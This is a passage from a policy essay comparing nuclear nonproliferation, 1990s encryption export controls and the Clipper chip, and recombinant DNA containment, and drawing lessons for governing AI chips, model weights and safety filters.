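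The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but they caused outsiders to lose track of the uranium it had already enriched. They may also have strengthened the argument within Iran for building a bomb, since treaty membership and inspections had not protected its plants. Whether the strikes were worthwhile depends mainly on whether Iran can still reach that uranium and whether it has decided to use it, which outsiders don't know.

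The dispute also kept the 2026 review conference from agreeing on a document, because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons and Iran refused it. This was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed document, and the next is in 2031. The failure suggests that the members no longer agree on how to enforce the treaty's pledges. It is a poor measure of how well the treaty restrains them, because the pledges remain in force without a new document and no other state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea did.

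### How much the treaty itself achieved

The treaty has about 190 members, and nearly all of those without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them. This does not show that the promise restrained them. If 180 governments had no wish for a bomb, they could join without giving anything up, and the compliance record would be excellent even if the treaty had never changed a government's mind.

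Several governments decided against nuclear weapons before they joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other's plants in the early 1990s, then joined in 1995 and 1998. South Korea joined after pressure from the United States, which made clear in the mid-1970s that a weapons programme would endanger their alliance. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and soon after gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Membership did not stop Iraq, Libya and North Korea from starting secret weapons programmes.

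In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from the wishes of the governments that joined it. They estimated how willing each government was to make such commitments from its behaviour towards other treaties, and adjusted for that willingness when comparing governments that had ratified with those that had not. Those that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a list of members, although no such estimate can capture everything a government privately wanted.

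A comparison of members with non-members will miss some of the treaty's effects. A government is more willing to go without the bomb if it believes that its neighbours will too, and inspections give it some reason to believe so. Regional treaties reinforce this, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined one that bans nuclear weapons from the region. In the South Korean case, it is hard to divide the credit between the treaty and the alliance with the United States, because the treaty contained a definite promise that Washington could demand and the alliance gave South Korea a reason to make it. The treaty probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for the low number of nuclear-armed states, but the alliances might have produced much of the same restraint in Europe and East Asia without it.

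### Whether civil nuclear help spreads weapons

In return for their pledge, members receive help with a technology that can bring them closer to a bomb. Reactors produce plutonium, and an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb fuel if its operators run it for longer. Engineers who learn on a civilian project can also move to a weapons project. Whether this help undermines the treaty is partly a statistical question, and political scientists disagree about the answer.

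Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially when they also faced threats to their security. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. He added short case studies of India and Pakistan to trace how the help had mattered. However, a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civil help, so the help could be an early sign of a weapons programme as well as a cause of one.

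Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) concentrates on a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive. A supplier gives sensitive help if it helps to design or build a weapon, provides a significant amount of bomb fuel, or helps to build a plant that could make such fuel. His data cover transfers from 1951 to 2000, and his cases include French help to Israel and the sales made by A.Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's enrichment programme. In a statistical analysis, he found that countries which received sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He disagrees with Fuhrmann, arguing that the danger came from sensitive help and not from ordinary civil cooperation. Kroenig's result is easier to explain, since sensitive help directly removes the hardest step in building a bomb. But there are few such transfers, so the result depends heavily on a handful of cases.

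Using historical and statistical evidence from 1954 to 2000, Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain nuclear weapons than countries without them. He accepts that an energy programme improves a country's technical ability, but it also draws inspectors and foreign intelligence services, which makes a weapons project harder to hide. A country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

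These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A country can train physicists abroad and run a research reactor for decades without ever having a power station. Help can also raise the risk even if most recipients never try to build a bomb. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a 0.3% chance each year of starting a weapons programme and that civil help doubles it. Over 30 years its chance rises from about 9% to about 16%, so roughly five recipients in six still never start. The three studies still disagree about ordinary civil help, but together they suggest that supplying plants that can make bomb fuel is dangerous, while supplying power stations under inspection is much less so.

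Export limits on those plants work only if countries cannot easily build their own. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp used the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries to question whether building them is so difficult. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder at high speed, so that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall and the gas nearer the centre becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Operators repeat the process through many linked machines. The older method needed an enormous plant and a lot of electricity, whereas a centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial building and is much easier to hide. Kemp found that countries could develop simple centrifuges with little or no outside help, and concluded that even developing countries may now be able to make bomb fuel themselves.

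Kemp studied historical cases, and his twenty countries are not a random sample, since governments that expected to fail may never have tried. Libya, by contrast, bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up in 2003. Export limits can also make a programme slower and easier to detect. But if Kemp is broadly right, restricting the supply of equipment has done less to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than many policymakers assumed, and the number of nuclear states is low more because most governments did not want the bomb. A policy of restraint then has to keep them from wanting it, through alliances and the expectation that others will hold back.

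### Would new nuclear states guard their weapons well?

All this effort is based on the assumption that more nuclear states would be worse. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, disputed this in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. He argued that nuclear weapons make war between their owners so destructive that leaders avoid it, and that this would be as true of new owners as of old ones. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies how organisations fail, disagreed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which he and Waltz wrote as a debate. They argued partly about whether leaders are rational and partly about control, since even a leader who does not want a war may command an organisation that loses a bomb or sets off a false alarm.

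Sagan had studied the American record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), reasoning that if a rich country with long experience had accidents, newcomers could hardly expect to avoid them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. The shooting set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them. In the same crisis, crews in Montana rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service rigged their equipment in a way that would have let them bypass the normal safeguards against an unauthorised launch.

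Safety measures can create dangers of their own. In January 1968 an American bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. The bomber was watching the radar station at Thule so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. Had the aircraft hit the station, or had one of its bombs produced a nuclear explosion, commanders could have mistaken the accident for such an attack.

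Sagan expected many new nuclear states to do worse. Some would have military governments with nobody outside the armed forces to check them, and some would have too little money for elaborate safety devices. Secret programmes would limit testing and criticism. He cited an Iraqi bomb design found after the Gulf War. One of the UN inspectors who found it thought a bomb built that way might explode if it fell off a desk. Rivals who share a border would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

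Waltz replied that none of the American accidents had led to a nuclear explosion. He thought a new nuclear state would have only a few weapons, which are easier to watch than the superpowers' tens of thousands. It would know that a mistake could lead to its own destruction. And since even a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an enemy, it would not need to keep them ready for immediate launch.

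His first point is weaker than it looks. The nuclear powers have had the bomb for a total of about 500 years, counting each state from its first test or first weapon, without an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. When something has never happened in n trials, the highest probability consistent with the record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about 3 divided by n. Here that allows a risk of up to 0.6% a year for each state, or about 5% a year for all nine together, which few people would call safe. The true figure may be far lower, but 500 years without an explosion are too few to show that. States that acquired the bomb after the first five account for only about 170 of those years, so the record is even weaker evidence about newcomers.

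India and Pakistan provide some of the best later evidence, and each side can use it. In March 2022 India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, the kind of accident Sagan would have expected. Pakistan did not retaliate, as Waltz would have expected.

In the arithmetic of several holders, Sagan argues that p is higher for new holders, while Waltz rejects the assumption that an extra holder can only add danger. If nuclear weapons prevent wars between the states that own them, that benefit must be weighed against the danger. But the benefit depends on good control, because a bomb that an officer can fire without orders, or that explodes in a crash, does not deter anyone. Sagan has the stronger argument about control, because Waltz's fails if even one newcomer is careless. Keeping the number of holders low can also make control harder in states that acquire the weapons anyway. For example,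 the treaty's rules became one of the official reasons for withholding weapon locks from Pakistan.

### Enriched uranium and advanced chips

Several leaders of AI companies have proposed an international AI body modeled on the IAEA. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that others need and cannot get elsewhere. For a bomb, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because models are software that people can copy, and because companies profit from making them widely available.

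Advanced chips come closest. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, dominates their production, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have still taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms can make up for worse hardware. They accept that export controls can delay the technology's spread, but think governments should decide how to use the delay instead of expecting to stop it.

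Defenders of chip controls think computing power is concentrated enough for the controls to work. Robichaud points out that training a leading model takes large clusters of computers, which outsiders can locate and observe. Cullen O'Keefe has proposed "Chips for Peace", named after the American programme that spread civil nuclear technology in the 1950s. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other inputs to countries that did not join.

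Kemp's history makes the contrast between chips and uranium less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Uranium ore is fairly common. The ability to enrich it is scarcer, but many countries have developed it for themselves. No country has yet reproduced the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips on its own. Judged by how few suppliers there are, chips may be the better chokepoint.

In other ways, uranium is easier to control than chips. Physics sets a rough minimum for the material in a bomb, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Inspectors can measure how far a sample of uranium is enriched, but a chip looks the same whether the project using it is dangerous or harmless. And every new bomb needs more material, whereas someone who obtains a finished model's weights can run it without the chips that trained it. So chip controls are better suited to slowing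 the development of the next frontier model than to keeping an existing ability out of reach.

Horowitz and Kahn also stress that even an old and crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This weakens the case for a fixed list of permitted holders, since no single threshold separates states that have AI from those that do not. They accept that a superintelligent system might create such a threshold by giving its builder a lasting lead, but consider this unproven.

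The description of an export cartel leaves out much of what kept the number of nuclear states low. Alliances gave governments a substitute for the bomb, and many came to think that owning one would bring them little. Including these factors doesn't make the comparison with AI work, because AI differs most from nuclear weapons in demand. Most governments could give up nuclear weapons without losing anything their citizens used, but giving up advanced AI would mean losing medicines, software and economic growth, which no defence pact could replace.

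Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web and reviewed 43 works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. Many of the uses she found do not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, examples of policies that failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals that might otherwise seem absurd. Researchers also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Her review maps how researchers use the analogy, so it cannot show that policies based on the analogy would work.

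One of the works she reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the NPT with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

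The objection to an export cartel also leaves open whether an international agency could inspect AI developers, a form of system-level control that does not require the number of developers to stay small. Robichaud sees a different obstacle to inspection. When he wrote, AI specialists had not agreed on which activities were unsafe, whereas the IAEA's inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities bring a country closer to a bomb.

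## Encryption export controls and government-held keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit strong encryption through two policies at once. Export controls, a form of technology-level nonproliferation, kept American products with strong encryption from most foreign buyers. The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993, was a form of system-level control. It offered the public strong encryption but let government agencies keep a key to every device.

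Anyone with a computer and a published method can write an encryption program, so governments have no scarce material to control, as they do with enriched uranium. The closest thing to a chokepoint was the American technology industry, which made more than half of the world's information technology sales and had to obey American law.

### What officials feared

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a near-monopoly on American cryptography. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, dates the change to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to that person, and a linked private key that unscrambles it. This let strangers exchange secrets without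 first meeting to agree on a key. Businesses wanted the technology once they began to connect their computers in the 1980s.

The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the directive behind the Clipper chip, warned that encryption could frustrate lawful wiretaps at home and "thwart foreign intelligence activities" when exported. If a drug ring encrypted its phone calls, police with a warrant could record them but not understand them. Intelligence agencies were in a worse position because they depended on most of the world's messages being readable, and no court could make a foreign government or terrorist group hand over its keys.

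The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), whose committee interviewed many officials, concluded that export controls on encryption had two main purposes. One was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which officials did not expect to stop forever. The other was to let the government see and influence what companies were developing, since any company that wanted to export an encryption product had to ask permission first.

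### Forty-bit keys for foreign customers

American law classed encryption as a munition, so exporters generally needed a State Department licence, which could take a long time to obtain. From 1992, mass-market software with keys of no more than 40 bits could qualify for easier treatment by the Commerce Department. A separate limit of 512 bits applied to the public keys that two computers used to agree on a secret key. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection.

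A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the government's own standard for unclassified data, used 56-bit keys, and trying all of those at the same speed would take about 2,700 years. An intelligence agency could use more and faster machines, but a few dozen extra bits would make the search too long for them too.

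The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The government made exceptions where weak encryption would plainly do harm. Banks could get strong encryption for financial transactions, and foreign branches of American companies could usually get a licence. But these exceptions had gaps. Intruders apparently copied computer files at one multinational's customer support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the rules had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site.

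The controls also weakened products inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but the free version online had weaker encryption because foreigners could download it. Most Americans chose the free version. Other companies found it too expensive to market and support two versions, so they sold the exportable one to everybody.

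The committee judged that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption abroad. American companies dominated the market for everyday software, and few foreign companies offered programs with encryption built in. But the committee noted that few Americans used encryption either, so lack of interest probably explained part of the delay. Major powers made their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice, and American export rules could not restrict those.

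### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clipper chip was a microchip for scrambling telephone calls. It relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the people communicating holds a copy of the key. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. During manufacture, the maker would split that key into two parts and deposit them in separate databases. The government chose the Treasury Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to keep these databases.

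For each call, the chip scrambled the conversation with a temporary key. It then scrambled the temporary key with its permanent key, and its serial number with a "family key" common to all the chips. It sent the results along with the call. Police who wanted to listen would have to:

1. get a court order and record the scrambled call;
2. use the family key to read the chip's serial number;
3. take that number and the court order to the two agencies and collect both parts of the permanent key;
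4. combine the parts and use the permanent key to recover the temporary one;
5. unscramble the call with the temporary key.

Splitting the key protected the public from a single corrupt or careless agency. As a simplified example, suppose a chip's key is 58. One agency holds a random number, 91, and the other holds 67. The two numbers add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Neither agency can learn anything about the key from its own number, so an illegal wiretap would require help from both agencies or theft from both.

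The White House presented the chip as a voluntary compromise that gave the police no new legal powers. The government planned to buy many of the devices, hoping the chip would become the market standard. Its cipher, called Skipjack, was stronger than most commercial ones. An outside panel estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking Skipjack by trying every key to fall to what breaking DES cost at the time. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than those of DES, so if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it must halve 24 times, which takes 36 years.

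The panel's approval did not settle the main objections, which were about who held the keys. Diffie told Congress that the plan would damage business security and civil rights without helping the police. On technical grounds, he objected that escrow again required people to trust a third party with their keys, which public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. Because the government kept Skipjack secret, independent researchers could not examine it freely. Two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that could let users keep the chip's encryption while shutting the government out.

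Criminals could have avoided even a flawless chip by using other encryption. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal or terrorist group would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. Supporters of the chip could fairly answer that many criminals are careless and use whatever phone the shops sell, but this assumes that shops mostly sell phones with the chip. The plan therefore needed strong encryption without escrow to stay scarce, and a voluntary scheme couldn't ensure that. The White House did not rule out legal limits on other encryption, which led opponents to suspect that a ban would follow.

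### Easier export in return for keys

In August 1995 the administration proposed to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits, as long as approved agents held copies of the keys. Under rules issued at the end of 1996, companies could export products of any strength after a single review if the products had "key recovery", a broader term for arrangements that let an authorised party obtain the key. For the next two years, companies could also export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery, but only if they committed to key recovery. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes this commitment as a plan for developing, manufacturing and marketing key-recovery products.

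The government was accepting the wider spread of strong encryption in return for more control over it. If it could obtain the keys, it would lose much less when foreign customers got the technology. It had reasoned similarly about its nuclear weapons, which it was more willing to station in Europe if it held the codes. But allies who wanted American bombs had to accept the locks that came with them. A German bank that didn't want the U.S. government to have access to its keys could buy encryption from a German company instead.

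Foreign governments were unenthusiastic about key recovery. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. The European Commission rejected the American proposals as bad for privacy and growth, and probably ineffective. Nearly a dozen specialists, including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that key recovery would make systems less secure, more expensive and harder to use. An archive of keys is also an attractive target for thieves.

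The offer made American products harder to sell even when they had no recovery feature. A committee that advised the government on encryption exports warned in 1998 that foreign customers were hearing, often from their own governments, that all American encryption had a back door. That September, the administration allowed exports of 56-bit products without any plan for key recovery. By then the offer had not brought wide acceptance of government access, and the companies were still complaining.

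### PGP, Bernstein and the foreign competition

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email and files. It soon reached users abroad, although people had uploaded it only to American sites. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations and closed the case without charges. By then, prosecuting him could not have removed the copies people already had.

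The National Research Council's committee explained that software was hard to contain because a disk with an encryption program looked like any other disk, and one copy smuggled abroad could produce an unlimited number of perfect copies. The hostile states that American intelligence most wanted to monitor were also the least likely to worry about software piracy. But the committee added that separate encryption programs were inconvenient and that few people used them. PGP therefore shows that export controls could not stop a determined user, but they could still slow the adoption of encryption by everyone else. This delay was of some use to intelligence agencies, because even important targets can be careless.

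Other opponents went to court. The State Department had let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook, but not a disk containing program code printed in it. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, on paper and online. He argued that computer code was speech, and that making him get a licence before publishing violated the constitutional protection of free speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999. The court later decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. The courts never settled the matter for the whole country, but Bernstein's victory made it riskier for the government to keep defending the old rules.

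Industry had more money at stake. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, projected that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The estimate was highly uncertain, but Congress took industry's complaint seriously. A bill to remove most of the controls eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House.

The companies' case depended on whether foreigners could buy equally good encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany. At least 167 of the products used strong ciphers, which the paper defined as certain alternatives to DES with longer keys. In total, 512 foreign companies in at least 67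 countries made or distributed encryption products.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of this survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them or how good they were. In 1996 the National Research Council's committee had looked at brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found serious weaknesses, such as a British program that accepted a key one character long. But the committee did not think comparable American products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged the two groups to be similar in quality. The survey is still good evidence that a buyer who wanted strong encryption could find it outside the United States.

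The controls helped some of those competitors to grow. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, could offer banks stronger encryption than the exported versions of American browsers provided. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software and had opened an American office. When a country restricts exports on its own, foreign companies have a reason to supply what it withholds, and their sales reduce the market dominance that made the restriction effective.

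On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove nearly all limits on exports of retail encryption, regardless of key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000 and also freed most published source code, the human-readable form of a program. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export and kept a licensing process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. The government had stopped trying to delay the spread of encryption to the public, but it kept much of its ability to see what companies were selling.

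### The cost that appeared in 2015

Programs on both sides of an internet connection must use the same cipher. While export controls were in force, engineers built weak "export-grade" ciphers into the software that secures web traffic, so that American and exported versions could communicate. After 2000 most websites no longer needed them, but many servers still accepted them.

In March 2015 researchers announced a vulnerability called FREAK, which could expose encrypted connections that fell back on these weak ciphers. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted them, as did 26.3% of all servers offering secure web connections and 9.6% of those at the million most popular domains. The first figure fell to 6.5% after operators began fixing their servers. On 10 March the sites still accepting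 the ciphers included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

A related vulnerability, Logjam, became public in May. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that it affected 8.4% of the million most popular domains, 3.4% of websites with trusted certificates and 14.8% of mail servers that offered encryption. Their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, traces the weak option to the American export rules of the 1990s and attributes its survival to a wish to stay compatible with old software.

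These figures measure how many servers were exposed, not how many were attacked. Kehl and colleagues call the vulnerabilities a direct result of having separate domestic and export-grade encryption. That is slightly too strong, because FREAK also required programming errors in browsers, and engineers had had 15 years to remove the old ciphers. But without the export rules, there would have been no export-grade ciphers to remove. The rules were meant to keep strong protection from foreigners, but they ended up weakening protection for Americans too.

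### What encryption can teach about AI

Once a model's weights are outside its developer's control, they are as hard to contain as PGP was. The United States has since placed two of Anthropic's models under an export order, and any such order is easier to enforce while the weights remain on the developer's computers. Building a comparable model takes far more than the modest resources and published mathematics Zimmermann used to write PGP. So the encryption case is a good guide to what happens after a model leaks or its developer publishes it, but not to how quickly others could build one from scratch.

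Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite encryption as one of several precedents for caution about "extraordinary" restrictions on AI. They point out that it became the foundation of online banking and shopping, which is strong evidence that its spread did a great deal of good. The harm is harder to count, because a terrorist message that nobody could read rarely shows up in statistics. But officials were right that criminals would use encryption, and its benefits to everyone else don't show that governments exaggerate the dangers of new software or should let it spread.

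Unlike many dangerous technologies, encryption mainly protects the people who use it. As a rough calculation, suppose that one user in 10,000 has bad intentions and that each honest user gains $100 a year. The spread of encryption then does more good than harm as long as the average bad user causes less than about $1 million of damage a year. The actual damage may well be lower, because encryption hides a criminal's messages but doesn't injure anyone by itself, and the police can still use informants, searches and records of who called whom.

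Suppose an AI model could guide an amateur through making a virus that starts a pandemic. Even if only one user in a million had bad intentions, the limit would be about $100 million per bad user, and a pandemic can cost trillions. Having the same instructions would not make the possible victims any safer. We can therefore learn almost nothing about such a capability from the good outcome with encryption.

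Finding flaws in software falls between these cases, since attackers and defenders can use the same tool. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for this have long been freely available and became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They accept that AI could still upset the balance for a time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Delay, the officials' original aim, looks more sensible here than it did for encryption, provided that defenders get the tool first and use the time to fix their systems. But if export rules keep the tool from foreign defenders, flaws may stay longer in software that Americans also use, as export-grade ciphers did.

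An AI company's filter that refuses dangerous requests can stop people who have no good alternative, just as the Clipper chip might have exposed criminals who bought whatever phone was on sale. The filter does much less against someone who can download an equally capable model without it. Even if a safeguard works perfectly, how well it protects the public depends partly on how far the technology has already spread.

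## Gene splicing and made-to-order DNA

Gene splicing joins pieces of DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. In 1974 some of the people who had developed the technique asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. After seven months, scientists replaced the pause with safety rules that set a level of protection for each experiment, and gene splicing spread around the world.

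### The pause of 1974

Certain enzymes cut DNA in a way that leaves sticky ends, which attach to other DNA with matching ends. A researcher can use these enzymes to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. When a bacterium that carries the plasmid multiplies, it copies the foreign gene too. By 1974 researchers had done this with genes from frogs and fruit flies.

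The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which grows easily in the laboratory. Biologists had worked with it for so long that Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* calls it perhaps the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut, where they exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If an altered strain escaped, its new genes might spread widely.

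Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, led a committee that set out this worry in a letter to *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

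Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A halt fails if one party breaks it. Several conditions helped this one hold. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments. The eleven who signed the letter included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and were giving up some of their own work. The request was also narrow, and it applied only until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the new DNA from spreading.

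### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries, along with some lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principles that researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement described four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

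| Level | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to cause worse or less treatable disease | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | An organism with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
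| High | An organism that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were the newest idea. A careless worker can defeat a physical barrier such as a laboratory wall or an air filter. Biological containment relies on host bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory, and on plasmids or viruses that cannot carry the new DNA into other organisms. Such bacteria should die if a worker spills them down the sink.

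Using both kinds of barrier multiplies the protection. Suppose a microbe escapes the laboratory in one experiment in a thousand, and a weakened microbe has a one-in-a-million chance of establishing itself outside. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is one in a billion. Berg and colleagues expected weakened hosts to improve safety by "many orders of magnitude", but they insisted that researchers test these hosts rigorously before relying on them.

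The participants also agreed to make improved hosts freely available to any interested investigator. Sharing a weakened bacterium, unlike sharing the locks on nuclear weapons, revealed no military secrets. Berg and colleagues had good reason to share the hosts because they expected laboratories with little experience to take up gene splicing, and they recommended courses to train them. They were trying to lower the risk from each laboratory before the number of laboratories rose. They also expected the new hosts to make the technique work better, so the safety measure probably helped gene splicing to spread.

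The new system kept a smaller halt in place. The statement deferred experiments that existing containment could not make safe enough, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes. It also deferred growing more than ten litres of any altered culture that could make a harmful product.

### The 1976 guidelines and how they loosened

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set physical and biological containment requirements for the rest. For one grade of weakened host, they allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to survive in conditions like those outside the laboratory. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants, but private companies that took no federal money could choose whether to comply.

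Some people thought the guidelines were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stopped the riskier experiments that the guidelines allowed for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The council then let the experiments proceed under slightly stricter local rules.

The NIH loosened its guidelines substantially in late 1978 and again over the next few years, until the rules exempted most routine experiments. Berg and colleagues had recommended starting with strong protection and revising it as knowledge improved. The new findings were mostly reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lived in flasks for decades and did poorly in the human gut even before anyone weakened it. Researchers also tested one of the original fears by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of an animal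 virus, and found the DNA in this form far less infectious than the virus itself.

Meanwhile the technique spread beyond universities. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin. Patients could buy the drug by the end of 1982. Manufacturers grew the bacteria in tanks far larger than ten litres. Within about a decade of the first experiments, gene splicing had grown from a handful of laboratories to an industry, and students now learn it as a routine skill.

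### Did containment make the spread safe?

No known epidemic has come from a gene-splicing experiment of the kind that worried Berg's committee. Supporters of containment can credit rules, training and weakened bacteria with keeping the risk from each laboratory low as the number of laboratories rose, while sceptics can argue that most of the experiments were never dangerous and did not need the rules.

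The NIH's loosening of the rules was a rough test of whether strict containment had been preventing frequent disasters. None followed, which supports the sceptic's view for routine work. Laboratories have also done a great many experiments. If they had done a million under the looser rules without an outbreak, the risk per experiment would very probably be below three in a million, by the same arithmetic as for nuclear accidents.

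But a million harmless experiments reveal little about the few that use very dangerous material. Those experiments stayed under strict containment, so there is no period of looser rules to compare them with, and their clean record is consistent with either explanation.

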